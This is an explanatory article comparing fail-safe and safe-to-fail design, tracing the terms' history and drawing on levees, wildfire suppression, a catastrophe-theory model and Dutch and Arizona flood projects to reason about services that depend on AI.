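# Fail-safe and safe-to-fail design for systems that depend on AI

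## The two design approaches and what their names mean

Fail-safe design and safe-to-fail design are two ways to prepare for the failure of something people depend on. Engineers practise fail-safe design when they raise a levee so high that they expect no flood ever to top it. A city practises safe-to-fail design when it builds a park beside a river and lets the river flood it. The houses behind the park stay dry, though someone has to clear mud off the paths afterwards.

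Fail-safe design aims to make failure very improbable. Safe-to-fail design expects failure and aims to reduce its cost by limiting its size, its spread and the time needed to recover. Multiplying the probability of failure by its cost gives the average loss, which can be the same for very different designs. Suppose a levee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year and its failure would cost $1 billion, while a park floods about once in ten years at a cost of $10 million. Both lose an average of $1 million a year. But the town with the park has a loss it can plan for every decade or so, while the town behind the levee will probably go for generations without a loss and may then face one large enough to ruin it.

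Any levee also has a design limit, the most severe event it is built to withstand. Engineers often base this limit on past records, for example the "100-year flood", which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. In the doctoral dissertation *Safe-To-Fail Infrastructure for Resilient Cities under Non-Stationary Climate*, Kim (2018) puts the service life of public works at typically 50 years and sometimes more than 100. If the yearly chance is 1 percent and each year is independent of the last, a levee has about a 40 percent chance of meeting a flood beyond its limit over 50 years, and about a 63 percent chance over 100. Kim adds that urban growth has been raising flood peaks and that the climate is changing, so the old records may no longer give the right figure.

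Indian Bend Wash in Scottsdale, Arizona, is an example of safe-to-fail design. The Army Corps of Engineers had suggested a concrete channel to carry stormwater through the city, but Scottsdale instead built an 18-kilometre belt of parks and golf courses that holds the water and lets it soak away. In 2014 a storm beyond the 100-year level hit the area. According to Kim, the wash took the excess runoff, which reduced flooding nearby, and helped drain the streets once the rain stopped.

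### Where the terms come from

William Clark coined the pair of terms in 1974 at a status report on the energy project of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). Jones, Holling and Peterman (1975) credit him in a footnote and define both terms in *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes*, using "safe-fail" where later authors write "safe-to-fail". C. S. Holling, an ecologist, had recently described resilience, the capacity of an ecosystem to absorb unexpected events and persist, and the paper applies that idea to management.

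They defined a fail-safe policy as one that tries to ensure that nothing goes wrong. Designers make the system foolproof and strong to reduce the probability of failure, and its managers often then behave as if that probability were zero. A safe-fail policy assumes that failure is inevitable and tries to limit the damage. Their examples of fail-safe thinking were nuclear safety engineering, fixed environmental and health standards, and flood-control dams. They granted that the approach had worked, but worried that its success had encouraged ever larger systems, until some failures became too damaging to learn from. For example, nobody could propose building a trial nuclear plant in order to learn from its failure.

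The paper illustrates safe-to-fail design with an anthropologist's account of a people in New Guinea who already lived by it. A taboo forbids eating pigs outside special ceremonies, so the pigs multiply and start to damage the gardens, and neighbours quarrel. When the quarrels get bad enough, the village holds a ceremony and eats the pigs. The trouble is frequent, predictable and manageable. This analogy proves little about dams or power plants. Beyond such analogies, the paper rests on a mathematical model in which making collapse rarer can also make it more severe. It was a working paper, which IIASA reviewed only lightly.

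Jones and colleagues described the two policies as ends of a spectrum and suggested combining them, with fail-safe design for the parts of a system that people know, monitor and control best. Clark later restated the idea with two of the same colleagues in *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* (Clark, Jones and Holling, 1979), a study of an insect that periodically devastates the forests of New Brunswick. They called for design that is "safe (or 'soft') in the inevitable event of its failure".

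The idea reached city planning by a less direct route. Ahern (2011), in *From fail-safe to safe-to-fail*, does not cite the 1975 paper and takes the idea from planners and landscape designers of the 2000s. Even so, Kim, Carvalhaes and colleagues, in *Leveraging SETS Resilience Capabilities for Safe-to-Fail Infrastructure and Climate Change*, credit Ahern with first describing the concept for urban planning. Ahern, a landscape architect, proposed five strategies:

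- Multifunctionality means that one piece of land does several jobs. The floodplain park along Buffalo Bayou in Houston is one of his examples.
- Redundancy and modularization mean that several separate units provide the same service, so that the breakdown of one does not end it. Chicago's Green Alleys handle stormwater site by site, where a central system would put all of it at risk together.
- Diversity, biological and social, means that the units doing a job respond differently to the same stress. Permeable paving, planted ditches and tree canopies all keep rain out of the drains, each by a different mechanism.
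- Multi-scale networks and connectivity mean that a function has more than one route, so that it survives the loss of a link. The Staten Island Bluebelt in New York combines drainage with wildlife habitat and recreation.
- Adaptive planning and design means treating a plan as a hypothesis: try it on a small scale, monitor the result, and revise.

Redundancy is easy to confuse with diversity. Two identical pumps provide redundancy but not diversity, so a flood that disables one will probably disable the other. Ahern gives examples for every strategy but no measurements, and he says that planners had hardly begun to put resilience into practice. A later paper by Helmrich and Chester, *Reconciling complexity and deep uncertainty in infrastructure design for climate adaptation*, compares five approaches to infrastructure, including fail-safe and safe-to-fail.

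### What "fail-safe" means to a railway, an airline and a planner

Clark's choice of words was unlucky in one respect, because engineers already used "fail-safe" for something else. WP Operating Department's *What the heck is an AUTOMATIC AIR BRAKE?* (1974), a railway training manual from the same year as Clark's coinage, applies the word to train brakes based on George Westinghouse's system. Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1869, used compressed air to apply the brakes. In his 1873 version, as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) describes it, every car has its own air reservoir and control valve, and the line along the train stays under pressure while the train runs. A drop in pressure applies the brakes, so if the train breaks in two, the line loses its air and the train stops.

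Westinghouse's arrangement changes what happens when a coupling parts, not how often couplings part. Equipment engineers call such a device "fail-safe" because when it fails it enters a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. The US rules on train control, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, define a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury or damage when the system fails. Under the less strict rule for ships, in the same code's *Failsafe*, designers look for the state with the "least critical consequence". A train can usually stop, but a ship that loses power in a narrow channel may have no harmless option.

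Aircraft engineers use "fail-safe" in yet another sense. *Discussion of the Differences Between Fail-Safe and Damage Tolerant Philosophies*, from the US aviation regulator (FAA), describes a fail-safe aeroplane as generally one that can survive the loss of an element, or even of an entire system, without catastrophe. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) defines a fail-safe structure more precisely as one that keeps its required strength for a period of unrepaired use after a principal element has failed or partly failed. Designers can achieve this by giving the load several paths, so that when one member breaks, neighbouring members carry its load. This is close to what planners call safe-to-fail design.

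The same FAA circular also uses the term "safe-life", which is closer to what planners mean by "fail-safe". A part's safe-life is the number of flights or landings during which fatigue is unlikely to weaken it below its design strength. Landing gear is the usual example, because its builders often cannot design it to survive a serious crack.

Writers on AI have added to the confusion. *Fail-Safe Patterns for AI Agent Workflows*, a blog post for software engineers, uses "fail-safe" for backup plans that keep a system running imperfectly when it would otherwise crash, which is also closer to safe-to-fail design. From here on, "fail-safe design" means only what planners mean by it, design that aims to make failure very improbable, and "reaching a safe state" means what Westinghouse's brake does.

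### Systems that depend on AI

An AI-dependent system is a service or institution that cannot do its job at an acceptable level when its AI component is wrong or absent. The AI might advise, as in a radiotherapy clinic where software proposes each treatment plan and a physician approves it, or act, as in a delivery firm whose robots drive themselves along the pavement. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on building products with machine learning, makes the same distinction, noting that software cannot hurt anybody by itself but can do so by moving a machine or by showing people results they act on.

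An organisation can use AI without depending on it. The clinic becomes dependent once its staff can no longer draw up a plan, or recognise a bad one, without the software. This can happen gradually, even if the software doesn't change. The delivery firm is dependent from its first day unless it keeps some couriers.

The choice between the two design approaches is then much like the choice on the river. *Safety* illustrates it with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A relief valve releases gas before the pressure gets that high, and can make even a tank with thinner walls safe. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls, because it makes mistakes rarer but doesn't reduce the harm each remaining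 mistake does. The chapter advises treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system accordingly.

People who deploy AI hold both attitudes. The title of an opinion piece by Sardana (2026), in *Mission-Critical AI*, includes the phrase "engineering systems that cannot fail". IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, a trade article from a professional association for privacy, starts from the premise that AI systems will fail and describes the task as keeping the failure from becoming a catastrophe.

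"Failure" here covers both outages and wrong outputs. In an outage, the AI gives no answer, so the clinic's screen stays blank or the robots stand still, and everybody knows that something is wrong. A wrong output arrives on time and looks like a right one. The FAA's rules make a similar distinction for aircraft structures. The older fail-safe standard assumed that a broken element would be obvious in a general inspection and that mechanics would soon repair it. The newer damage-tolerance standard requires inspections for hidden cracks, timed to how fast they grow in that particular part. An outage is obvious, like the broken element, but somebody has to look for wrong outputs, as inspectors do for hidden cracks.

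A defence against one of these faults may not protect against the other. With a second software supplier, the clinic can keep working through an outage at the first, but if the second supplier's program makes the same mistakes, it will confirm a bad plan. A physician who checks every plan can catch errors, but she cannot treat anyone during an outage if she has forgotten how to plan without the software.

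### Small, local and recoverable

"Reduce the cost of failure" is hard to act on without more detail. The abstract of *The Infrastructure Trolley Problem* (2019) notes that earlier writers had presented safe-to-fail as the opposite of fail-safe without specific guidance on how to apply it. Designers can check a system against the idea by asking whether its failures are small, local and recoverable. A failure is small if each instance does little harm. It is local if it affects few users, machines or places before somebody stops it. Software engineers call the extent of these effects the "blast radius". A failure is recoverable if people can restore the service and repair the damage at an acceptable cost and within a useful time.

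Each question applies to the lost service and to the harm that follows from it, which Kim treats as two types of failure. A storm drain that cannot carry the rain has failed in its service. The flooded homes and lost livelihoods that result are a second failure, which conventional design standards address far less. For a safe-to-fail system, Kim describes an intermediate state between working and complete failure, in which the service stops but most of the harm stays inside the system. Indian Bend Wash is roughly in this state when it floods, because nobody can play golf there but the neighbourhood is better off than if the wash had stayed dry.

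An AI-dependent system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn and arrives late passes all three. If a bad map update strands every robot in the city on the same morning, each stranding is still trivial and one person can fix it, but the failure is no longer local and the firm may not have enough people to send. For such cases, *Safety* recommends techniques that include containment, which stops one component's mistake from spreading to others, and automated actions that people can undo.

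In the clinic, by contrast, a wrong plan that gets past the physician may affect only one patient, but the radiation can't be taken back. The clinic's best protection is therefore to catch the bad plan before treatment begins.

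## How preventing small failures can make the rare one larger

The clinic is right to stop every bad plan it can. But over many years and across a whole system, preventing small failures can make the rare one larger, an effect that Jones and colleagues tried to model mathematically. They used catastrophe theory, then a new branch of topology, which deals with systems that change smoothly for a while and then jump. One of their examples is a coral reef and the crown-of-thorns starfish that feed on it. When the starfish multiply, the coral withstands the extra grazing up to a threshold and then collapses quickly.

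### The cusp model

The model has three quantities. The condition of the system, x, might be the amount of living coral. The pressure on it, b, might be the number of starfish, which rises and falls in ways that nobody controls. The last quantity, a, stands for whatever else determines how much pressure the system can take. The system settles where

x³ + ax + b = 0

If a is positive, x declines smoothly as b rises and nothing ever jumps. If a is negative, there is a range of b in which the system can rest in either a high state or a low one, and it stays in whichever it already occupies. Define h as √(−a/3). A healthy reef then survives until b reaches a margin W, equal to 2h³. Beyond that point the high state no longer exists, and x drops from h to −2h, a fall of 3h. (The zero point of x is arbitrary, so a negative value only means a low one.)

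With a = −3, for example, h is 1 and the margin is 2. The reef is at about 1.73 when b is zero, declines to 1 as b rises to 2, and then drops to −2, a fall of 3. With a = −12, h is 2, the margin is 16 and the fall is 6, so the margin is eight times as wide and the fall is twice as deep. Because a sets both, widening the margin by changing a also deepens the fall.

Recovery also gets harder. Once the coral has collapsed, the low state stays stable even after the pressure b falls back below W, and the system jumps back up only when b drops below −W. That is a drop from 2 to −2 with a = −3, and from 16 to −16 with a = −12.

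Some protective measures avoid this side effect. In the model, culling starfish lowers b without changing a, so collapse becomes rarer but no deeper. Jones and colleagues expected real measures to change both a and b, but had no data to show this. They warned that the trade-offs in their equation, the simplest one that produces this kind of jump, may not carry over to real systems. They also assumed that the system stays the same whether or not it collapses, so the model leaves out anything that builds up or is forgotten during quiet years.

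### When a wider margin raises the average loss

Jones and colleagues also looked at how the average loss, which they called the liability, changes with the margin. When h is zero there is no fall, so there is no loss. As the margin opens, the average loss at first rises, because collapses now cause some loss and are still fairly common. It then normally peaks and declines, because the margin grows with the cube of h and very large pressures are rare. Only an "extremely steep" rise in the loss per collapse would outweigh the falling probability. In the model, wide margins, and so fail-safe design, are therefore mostly better for reducing the average loss.

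They left readers to try curves for the cost and the probability, so the following arithmetic is not theirs. Suppose b follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Widening the margin from 2 to 4 cuts the chance that b exceeds it from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 32,000, while the fall deepens by only 26 percent. The average loss would rise only if the deeper fall cost more than 700 times as much as the shallower one.

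The conclusion can reverse if extreme pressures are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of exceeding W is proportional to W^(−α), and the loss from a collapse is proportional to h^k. Since W is proportional to h^3, the average loss is proportional to h^(k − 3α). Widening the margin therefore raises the average loss whenever k is greater than 3α.

| α | k | If h doubles, collapse becomes | Each collapse becomes | The average loss |
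|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 times rarer | 4 times costlier | halves |
| 1 | 4 | 8 times rarer | 16 times costlier | doubles |
| 2 | 4 | 64 times rarer | 16 times costlier | falls to a quarter |

For the loss to double, both conditions must be severe. With α = 1, a pressure twice as large is still half as likely, and with k = 4, a fall twice as deep does sixteen times as much damage. Damage can plausibly grow that fast when a deeper fall also takes away the means of recovery, as when a flood destroys both a town's houses and its employers.

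In any case, Jones and colleagues did not want designers to minimise the average loss. They said that doing so would lead to poor conclusions "for the survivors as well as the victims", but did not explain why. One possible reason is that nobody experiences the average, since the town behind the levee has either no loss or a ruinous one. Their preference for safe-to-fail design rests on this kind of judgement at least as much as on the mathematics.

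### Beer and Casti's case for wide margins

The paper was partly a reply to two colleagues at the same institute who had used the same curve to give the opposite advice. *Investment against Disaster in Large Organizations* (Beer and Casti, 1975) dealt with firms, cities and public services. It argued that if managers narrow the range in which both states are possible to a single line, life is "plain sailing" on either side, but crossing the line brings catastrophe without warning. Managers who widen the range spend more of their time in danger. Beer and Casti proposed that this makes them sensitive to risk, so that they move money and effort in time to avert a disaster. Jones and colleagues restated this as an argument that a wide range gives managers longer to react after the pressure starts to climb.

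That holds only if the managers have identified the right pressure and are watching it. Beer and Casti's own example suggests that managers may often fail to do so. Beer had seen morale collapse in several organisations, and each time management blamed salaries when the staff lacked information. Research on hospitals had found much the same among nurses, who needed to know more about how to look after their patients. A wide margin in one pressure gives managers no extra time if they are watching a different one. Beer and Casti's evidence was Beer's experience and a colleague's six cases of disasters that nobody had foreseen. They called their view a hypothesis, and they did not count the managers who had wide margins and failed anyway.

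Holling criticised Beer and Casti's paper at a workshop in July 1975, though neither of them is on the attendance list. Clark and Swain's notes, *Hypotheticality, Resilience and Option Foreclosure* (1975), record his objection that the paper had missed the deeper fall that comes with the wider margin. Harry Swain, a geographer, then drew a map with the cost of failure on one axis and its probability on the other. He put a kind of heaven, though a dull one, where both are low, and Armageddon where both are high. The real choices lie in a broad band between these corners, where people can trade cost against probability to some extent. Safe-to-fail policies sit at the end of the band where failures are frequent but cost little, and Beer and Casti's advice leads to the other end, where failures are rare but costly. The park and the levee that each lose $1 million a year would sit at opposite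 ends. Swain added an arrow to show technology pushing everyone away from the safe corner.

The map compares policies, but it doesn't explain why preventing failures in one place should make the next failure there worse. The cusp model builds this effect in through the number a, but in a real system at least three processes could cause it, and each calls for a different remedy. With accumulated hazard, whatever feeds the large failure builds up because small failures no longer use it up. With added exposure, people who feel protected put more in harm's way. With lost practice, people who never have to deal with a failure forget how.

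### Building behind levees

Levees are the standard example of added exposure. White (1945) wrote in a geography dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, that "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man." Farming and logging upstream had made floods worse in a few river basins, but elsewhere, he argued, the floods had changed little while people moved into their path. Many earlier flood reports had assumed that future losses would match past ones, so they left out whatever people would build once they had protection.

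White counted some of this building among the possible benefits of protection. In the Miami Valley in Ohio, for example, business districts expanded and rebuilt on the flood plain after the flood of 1913. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which had planned many of the works he questioned, later credited him with showing that flood defences can increase the damage when unsuspecting people develop the land behind them. A levee that makes flooding ten times rarer lowers the average loss as long as the property at risk grows less than tenfold because of it, but each added house increases the loss when a flood does occur.

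Measuring this took decades. In the 1950s White led a team that used aerial photographs and counts of buildings on the ground, and they found the existing data "ill-related and confused", according to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covered far more ground, with thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of land-use records. It compared the land behind each levee with the surrounding county, before and after the levee was built. After construction, urban growth sped up more behind the levees than around them, especially in the central and western states. In some counties, though, growth slowed after the levee was built, and the researchers think that laws and regulations gradually reversed the effect.

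They measured built-up land, not risk. Many studies conclude that levees raise total risk because they attract so much property that it outweighs the reduction in flooding. However, *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025) finds that the size of the effect depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions about household behaviour. A study of the Mississippi River system, which UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* summarises, found that levees increased the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them, but also prevented $51 million of damage a year in the district studied. So there is good evidence that American levees attracted building, at least for some decades, but much less agreement on whether people would have been better off without them.

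### Putting out small fires

Preventing small failures lets hazard build up only if those failures would have used up something that feeds a larger one. According to Jones and colleagues, managers in New Brunswick had held down the spruce budworm, an insect that kills fir trees, for more than 25 years. They knew that if control ever lapsed, the outbreak would be much worse than the one they had started with. Forest fires are the better-studied case. A small fire burns dead wood, so putting it out leaves more fuel for the next one.

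*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) separates this build-up of fuel from the "suppression bias", an effect that is easy to mistake for it. Firefighters can put out mild fires but often cannot stop fierce ones, so the fires that people see are the fierce ones, even if the forest holds no more fuel than before.

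Hardly any landscape is free of firefighting, so researchers had no natural comparison and used a simulation. They generated fires with random ignition days and weather, and ran each one under several policies, from no suppression to a maximum effort in which crews arrive within an hour. In the model, as in reality, suppression has almost no effect above a certain fire intensity. Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was on average more than double that without suppression. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the burned area, compared with 4 percent without suppression. American records are similar to the suppressed case, as 1 percent of fires account for 98 percent of the burned area.

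Average severity rose in these figures because suppression removed the mild burning and left the severe burning, even though the total area burned fell. The figures do not show that suppression made any particular fire worse, because each simulated fire had the same weather and fuel under every policy, and no fire affected the fuel available to a later one. Someone who judged the policy only by the fires that escaped suppression would think it had done more harm than it had.

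The same simulation does give an idea of the size of the accumulated hazard, because it also varied the amount of fuel. It used a build-up rate from earlier modelling of western American forests with and without suppression. At that rate, about a century of extra fuel raises the average severity by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 3. This part of the evidence matches the 1975 paper's claim that preventing fires now makes later fires burn harder. It still rests on models, though the simulation study treats the build-up itself as well known.

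The researchers also tested a policy closer to safe-to-fail design, in which crews let mild fires spread and concentrate on the fiercer ones they can still stop. Under most conditions, this policy led to less high-severity burning than leaving every fire alone, by about 15 to 17 percent on average. The researchers acknowledge that it is not always practical or safe, particularly near houses, and that it would probably cause light smoke more often.

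Prevention did better in the Mediterranean landscapes simulated in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*. Strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89 percent, and large fires made up a smaller share of what still burned. A weaker, opportunistic strategy cut the area by only about 9 to 11 percent. I don't think the two simulations contradict each other outright, because they model different forests and different firefighting. But they suggest that how well prevention works depends a lot on whether the defence still works against the largest events or only against the small ones.

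### What could carry over to AI

None of these studies measured a service that depends on AI, so they apply to one only by analogy. Accumulated hazard seems the weakest of the three analogies. Unlike dead wood, which piles up when nobody burns it, a flaw in a model does not grow just because nobody has triggered it. Postponed changes could accumulate, however. If the delivery firm puts off map updates for a year because each one strands a few robots, it will eventually have to install a year's worth of changes together, and a mistake in them could strand far more robots.

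The suppression bias probably carries over better. Suppose the clinic adds an automatic check that rejects any plan with an absurd dose. The check will catch crude errors and miss the ones that look reasonable, so a larger share of the errors reaching the physician will be hard to spot. Patients are still safer, since fewer bad plans get through. The danger is that someone tests the physician on crude errors and concludes that she can catch the errors that remain.

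Preventing small failures may also leave people without practice in handling them. To counter this, Holling proposed at the 1975 workshop that a system should rehearse unpleasant surprises, like boat drill on a cruise ship. Neither he nor Jones and colleagues measured what happens to people who never rehearse. Ding, Lin and colleagues mention that levees can make people less prepared, but they did not test this. The same could happen in the clinic, where a physician who almost never sees a bad plan may stop looking for one. Finding out whether people do lose skills this way would require studies of the people themselves, because evidence from floods and fires cannot settle the question.

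Added exposure looks like the most serious of the three for AI-dependent systems, because software can gain users much faster than a flood plain gains houses. Suppose ten clinics buy their planning software from one company, and about once a year a faulty update disrupts all of them. The company improves its testing until this happens only once in ten years, and because of that record its customers grow to 200 clinics. Each faulty update now disrupts 20 times as many clinics. The average number of disruptions across all clinics rises from 10 a year to 20, although the software is ten times more reliable. The added clinics presumably benefit in return for the risk, as the businesses in the Miami Valley did.

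Exposure can also grow inside a single clinic if staff respond to the software's good record by giving it harder cases or dropping a second check. Researchers could test for this by recording how many clinics rely on the software, and for which cases, before and after each improvement in its reliability. Ding, Lin and colleagues used a similar approach to test for increased building behind levees.

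## Planning in advance where a flood does its damage

Planners who expect a flood to eventually exceed their defences can still influence which land it covers. They first pick a flood beyond the design limit and trace what would fail and who would suffer. Next they compare the ways the system could fail and choose the least bad one. Then they build the system to fail that way and prepare for the recovery.

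*Leveraging SETS resilience capabilities for safe-to-fail infrastructure under climate change* (Kim, Carvalhaes and colleagues, 2022) compares how the two approaches handle an event that exceeds the design limit. A fail-safe system often shuts down to save its structure, and its owners then rebuild it as it was. A safe-to-fail system gives up a function that its designers chose beforehand, and its owners may change it afterwards. For example, a safe-to-fail designer might lower and reinforce a stretch of road on a flood plain instead of fitting larger storm drains, as a conventional designer would. In an intense storm, the drains then overflow across the road into a wetland, where the water does little damage, and drivers can't use the road for a while.

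Adding greenery doesn't make a design safe-to-fail. Kim's example is a small rain garden that floods its surroundings when it overflows, because nobody planned for the overflow. A levee can be part of a safe-to-fail plan, as on the Mississippi in 2011, when engineers deliberately destroyed one to control an extreme flood.

### Ranking the options in Phoenix

In a 2017 study, Kim and five colleagues worked through the early steps for the roads of Phoenix, Arizona. They chose the storm of 8 September 2014, which also filled Indian Bend Wash. Averaged over the city, it was roughly a 116-year event, though at some gauges it was close to a 1,000-year one. It flooded 200 houses and 30 roads, and cars went under water on an interstate highway after a pumping station failed.

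The researchers traced what fails by feeding rainfall from 41 gauges into a model of the city's main drains, which had 230 inlets. Water overflowed at 22 of them. They repeated the run with rainfall projected for 2045–2074, which was 16 to 18 percent heavier. The number of overflowing inlets rose only to 28, but the volume of overflow grew by about a third, presumably because the drains were already full and most of the extra rain stayed on the street. Future floods in the model therefore occur in much the same places as today's, which helps in planning for them. The researchers had no measured flood volumes to check the model against, but the flooded places matched news and social media reports fairly well.

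They estimated the consequences by multiplying the overflow near each road by its daily traffic. Arterial roads scored as by far the most vulnerable, while interstate highways and major collector roads scored about the same as each other. Kim points out that drivers have more trouble finding a way around a closed interstate, which the scores don't reflect.

To compare options, the team collected 31 measures against road flooding and listed 19 design characteristics from the literature, six fail-safe and 13 safe-to-fail. They scored each measure one or zero on every characteristic and every type of road, then combined the scores using seven sets of weights. Flood storage ranked first when only the fail-safe characteristics counted, and a planted basin that holds water and lets it soak away ranked first when only the safe-to-fail ones did. The basin was in the top five under all seven sets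 of weights, and the team recommended it to the city along with emergency floodways and better weather information for roads.

The ranking shows how well each measure fits a description of good design, but not how much water it would hold, what it would cost or which houses it would protect. The method can shorten a list of options, but it can't identify the least bad failure. The researchers also took their weights from published papers instead of asking the people affected, as planners normally would, and those papers disagreed about whether redundancy is fail-safe or safe-to-fail.

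To do that, planners have to compare the harms. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis covers damage to property, roads and crops, and the cost of emergency services and rebuilding. Kim would add deaths, displacement, lost business, unemployment, ill health and psychological stress. Nobody can put a reliable price on some of these, so Kim proposes that officials, engineers and residents rank them together.

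### Room for the River and the flood of July 2021

Room for the River is a Dutch programme that gives rivers more land to flood, so that they rise less beside towns. At Lent, where floods were frequent and getting worse, planners turned nearby farmland into a planted area that takes water from the river after heavy rain and serves as a park when dry. According to Kim, the project took about ten years, during which planners consulted local governments, engineers and residents. The programme also prepares for recovery by compensating farmers for lost crops. Kim and colleagues say this is far cheaper than raising and maintaining levees but give no figures.

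In July 2021, extreme rain severely tested this kind of design on the river Maas, also called the Meuse. Since the floods of 1993 and 1995, the Meuse Works project had been making more room for the river and raising and strengthening dikes, according to EURCOLD, a European group of dam engineers. Wageningen University & Research reports that the flow at Maastricht rose from 50 to 3,310 cubic metres a second in two days. *Analyse Hoogwater Maas juli 2021* (2022), by the Dutch national water authority Rijkswaterstaat, puts the peak nearby at about 3,284 cubic metres a second, a flow expected about once in 125 years.

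The Meuse's peak flow upstream in 2021 was the highest on record, but *The 2021 flood event in the Dutch Meuse and tributaries* found that water levels further downstream were lower than in previous floods. EURCOLD compares the level at Venlo, about 100 kilometres downstream, to a 25-year flood, and the level at Gennep, further down, to a 10-year flood.

The extra room for the river explains only part of this. The flood was also short, and a short peak flattens as it travels. *Sedimentation from an extreme event along an intensively managed fluvial system* (Hudson, 2022) reports that the flood lasted three to four days. A table from IPLO, a Dutch government information service, gives a rough idea of both effects. Levels are in metres above the Dutch reference level, and places are listed from upstream to downstream.

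| Place | Long flood of 1995, measured | Short flood of 2003, measured | Flow of 1995 after the Meuse Works, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgharen | 45.71 | 45.65 | 44.49 |
| Well | 15.43 | 14.95 | 15.07 |
| Lith | 6.54 | 5.74 | 6.23 |

The works lower a flood like that of 1995 by 1.22 metres at Borgharen, but by only 0.31 metres at Lith. The short flood of 2003 was nearly as high as the 1995 flood at Borgharen, but 0.80 metres lower than it at Lith. If the 2021 flood followed the same pattern, the works account for most of the reduction in water levels upstream, and the flood's short duration accounts for more of it far downstream. *Hoogwater 2021 Feiten en Duiding*, a report by the Dutch flood-safety network Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid, also gives both causes. A longer flood with the same peak would have been a harder test.

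Issues in Science and Technology's *“Safe-to-Fail” Infrastructure* (2021) credits a new catchment zone of 1,300 acres, about 5.3 square kilometres, with saving an area along the Maas from destruction. If filled to a depth of 2 metres, a basin of that size would hold about 10.5 million cubic metres. The whole river at its 2021 peak would fill it in less than an hour. But if the basin takes only the top 100 cubic metres a second of the flow, it can do so for about 29 hours, long enough to lower a short peak. Filling has to start at the right time, because a basin that fills too early has no room left when the peak arrives.

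Some residents escaped flooding by three centimetres. VU Amsterdam reports that the water rose up to half a metre higher than predicted in some places, partly because the flood reshaped the riverbed, and that uneven widening of the river had increased the risk. Staatsbosbeheer's *Analyse waterstandsverloop Grensmaas tijdens hoogwater juli 2021* found some places on a widened stretch where the river stood higher than in the earlier floods. DW's *Flood-control project prepares the Netherlands for future* (2021) describes how a wall in the village of Neer, completed a few months earlier, held the river back with the water almost at the top. Dutch Water Sector reports that emergency crews also had to sandbag weak levees. So the safe-to-fail parts of the system still depended on fail-safe design at their edges, where a wall or dike had to hold.

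Researchers led by Delft University of Technology estimated that the flood as a whole caused €350 million to €600 million in damage, more than in 1993 or 1995 (TU Delft, *High water Limburg summer 2021 more drastic than river floods*, 2021). Much of the damage occurred in the valley of the Geul, a tributary, where making room on the main river does little to protect towns.

### Indian Bend Wash

Directing floodwater took less engineering at Indian Bend Wash in Scottsdale. Good Anthropocenes describes the wash as a historic flood plain that people had built on during the 20th century. The city keeps parks and golf courses there, so the water can go where it tends to go anyway. Kim adds that residents took part in the design, and that the designers considered what would happen once the wash was full, including how well nearby areas could recover.

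Kim's account of the 2014 storm doesn't compare the wash with the concrete channel that the Army Corps had suggested, so we can't tell from it which would have done better that day. The channel might also have carried the water away. The stronger arguments for the wash are that an overflow starts from a golf course and that the land is useful when it isn't flooded. But because people use the land, each flood also does more harm. Scottsdale has been updating its plans, and Kim and colleagues report that the city is asking residents how they would be affected when an overflow closes the parks and aquatic centres.

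### The infrastructure trolley problem

Anyone who decides where a flood should go also decides who gets flooded. *The Infrastructure Trolley Problem*, a 2019 paper by Kim and three colleagues, is named after a thought experiment in ethics in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will hit one. Planners face a similar choice before they build, which Kim calls "choosing winners and losers" in the dissertation, because a planned failure protects some places by letting others flood.

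Suppose a river has a town on one bank and farms on the other. About once in 100 years, a flood breaks one of the two levees, with equal odds. A flood would cost the town $1 billion or the farms $10 million, so the town loses an average of $5 million a year and the farms $50,000. If planners lower the levee on the farm side, every such flood goes there. The town's average loss falls to almost nothing, while the farmers' doubles to $100,000. The town could pay for all the farmers' losses and still be far better off. The bystander at the lever doesn't have this option, because nobody can compensate the person on the other track.

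The farmers may not have consented, because planners can consult them for ten years and still outvote them. Kim and colleagues warn that if planners don't include people who would struggle to cope with illness or unemployment, planned failures may make those people more vulnerable. They also acknowledge that it is hard to involve everyone in a large and varied city.

Compensation works well for a lost crop, which has a market price, but less well for a family that has to leave its home or for years of worry about the next flood. Comparing losses in money also tends to send the water towards cheap land. In the Netherlands that was often farmland, but in a city it could easily be the poorest neighbourhood.

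Safe-to-fail planning can also make responsibility unclear. When a conventional levee fails, its designers can point to the manual or climate model they followed. Kim and colleagues argue that safe-to-fail planning spreads responsibility among the many experts and residents who took part, which makes the likely consequences clearer but can hamper recovery if they do not work together. In an earlier manuscript, they wrote that it is unclear how much responsibility the decision-makers themselves bear.

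Defenders of planned failure can reply that prevention also distributes losses, though not explicitly. A city that raises the levee in front of its business district but not the next one also influences who gets flooded. A higher levee on one bank can push more water onto the other. Kim adds that conventional design has a hidden bias, because it serves "the many" only as far as their losses are easy to calculate.

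This reply answers the complaint that safe-to-fail planning creates winners and losers where there were none. But it doesn't settle what the town owes the farmers, whose chance of a flood has doubled because of a decision made for other people's benefit. If anything, a written plan strengthens their claim to payment and a say in the decision, because it shows exactly who will bear the loss.

### What a planned failure needs

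The Dutch and American designs worked because planners knew the hazard, had a physical boundary to contain it, could expect some warning, and chose a loss that people could recover from. An AI-dependent system only partly meets these conditions.

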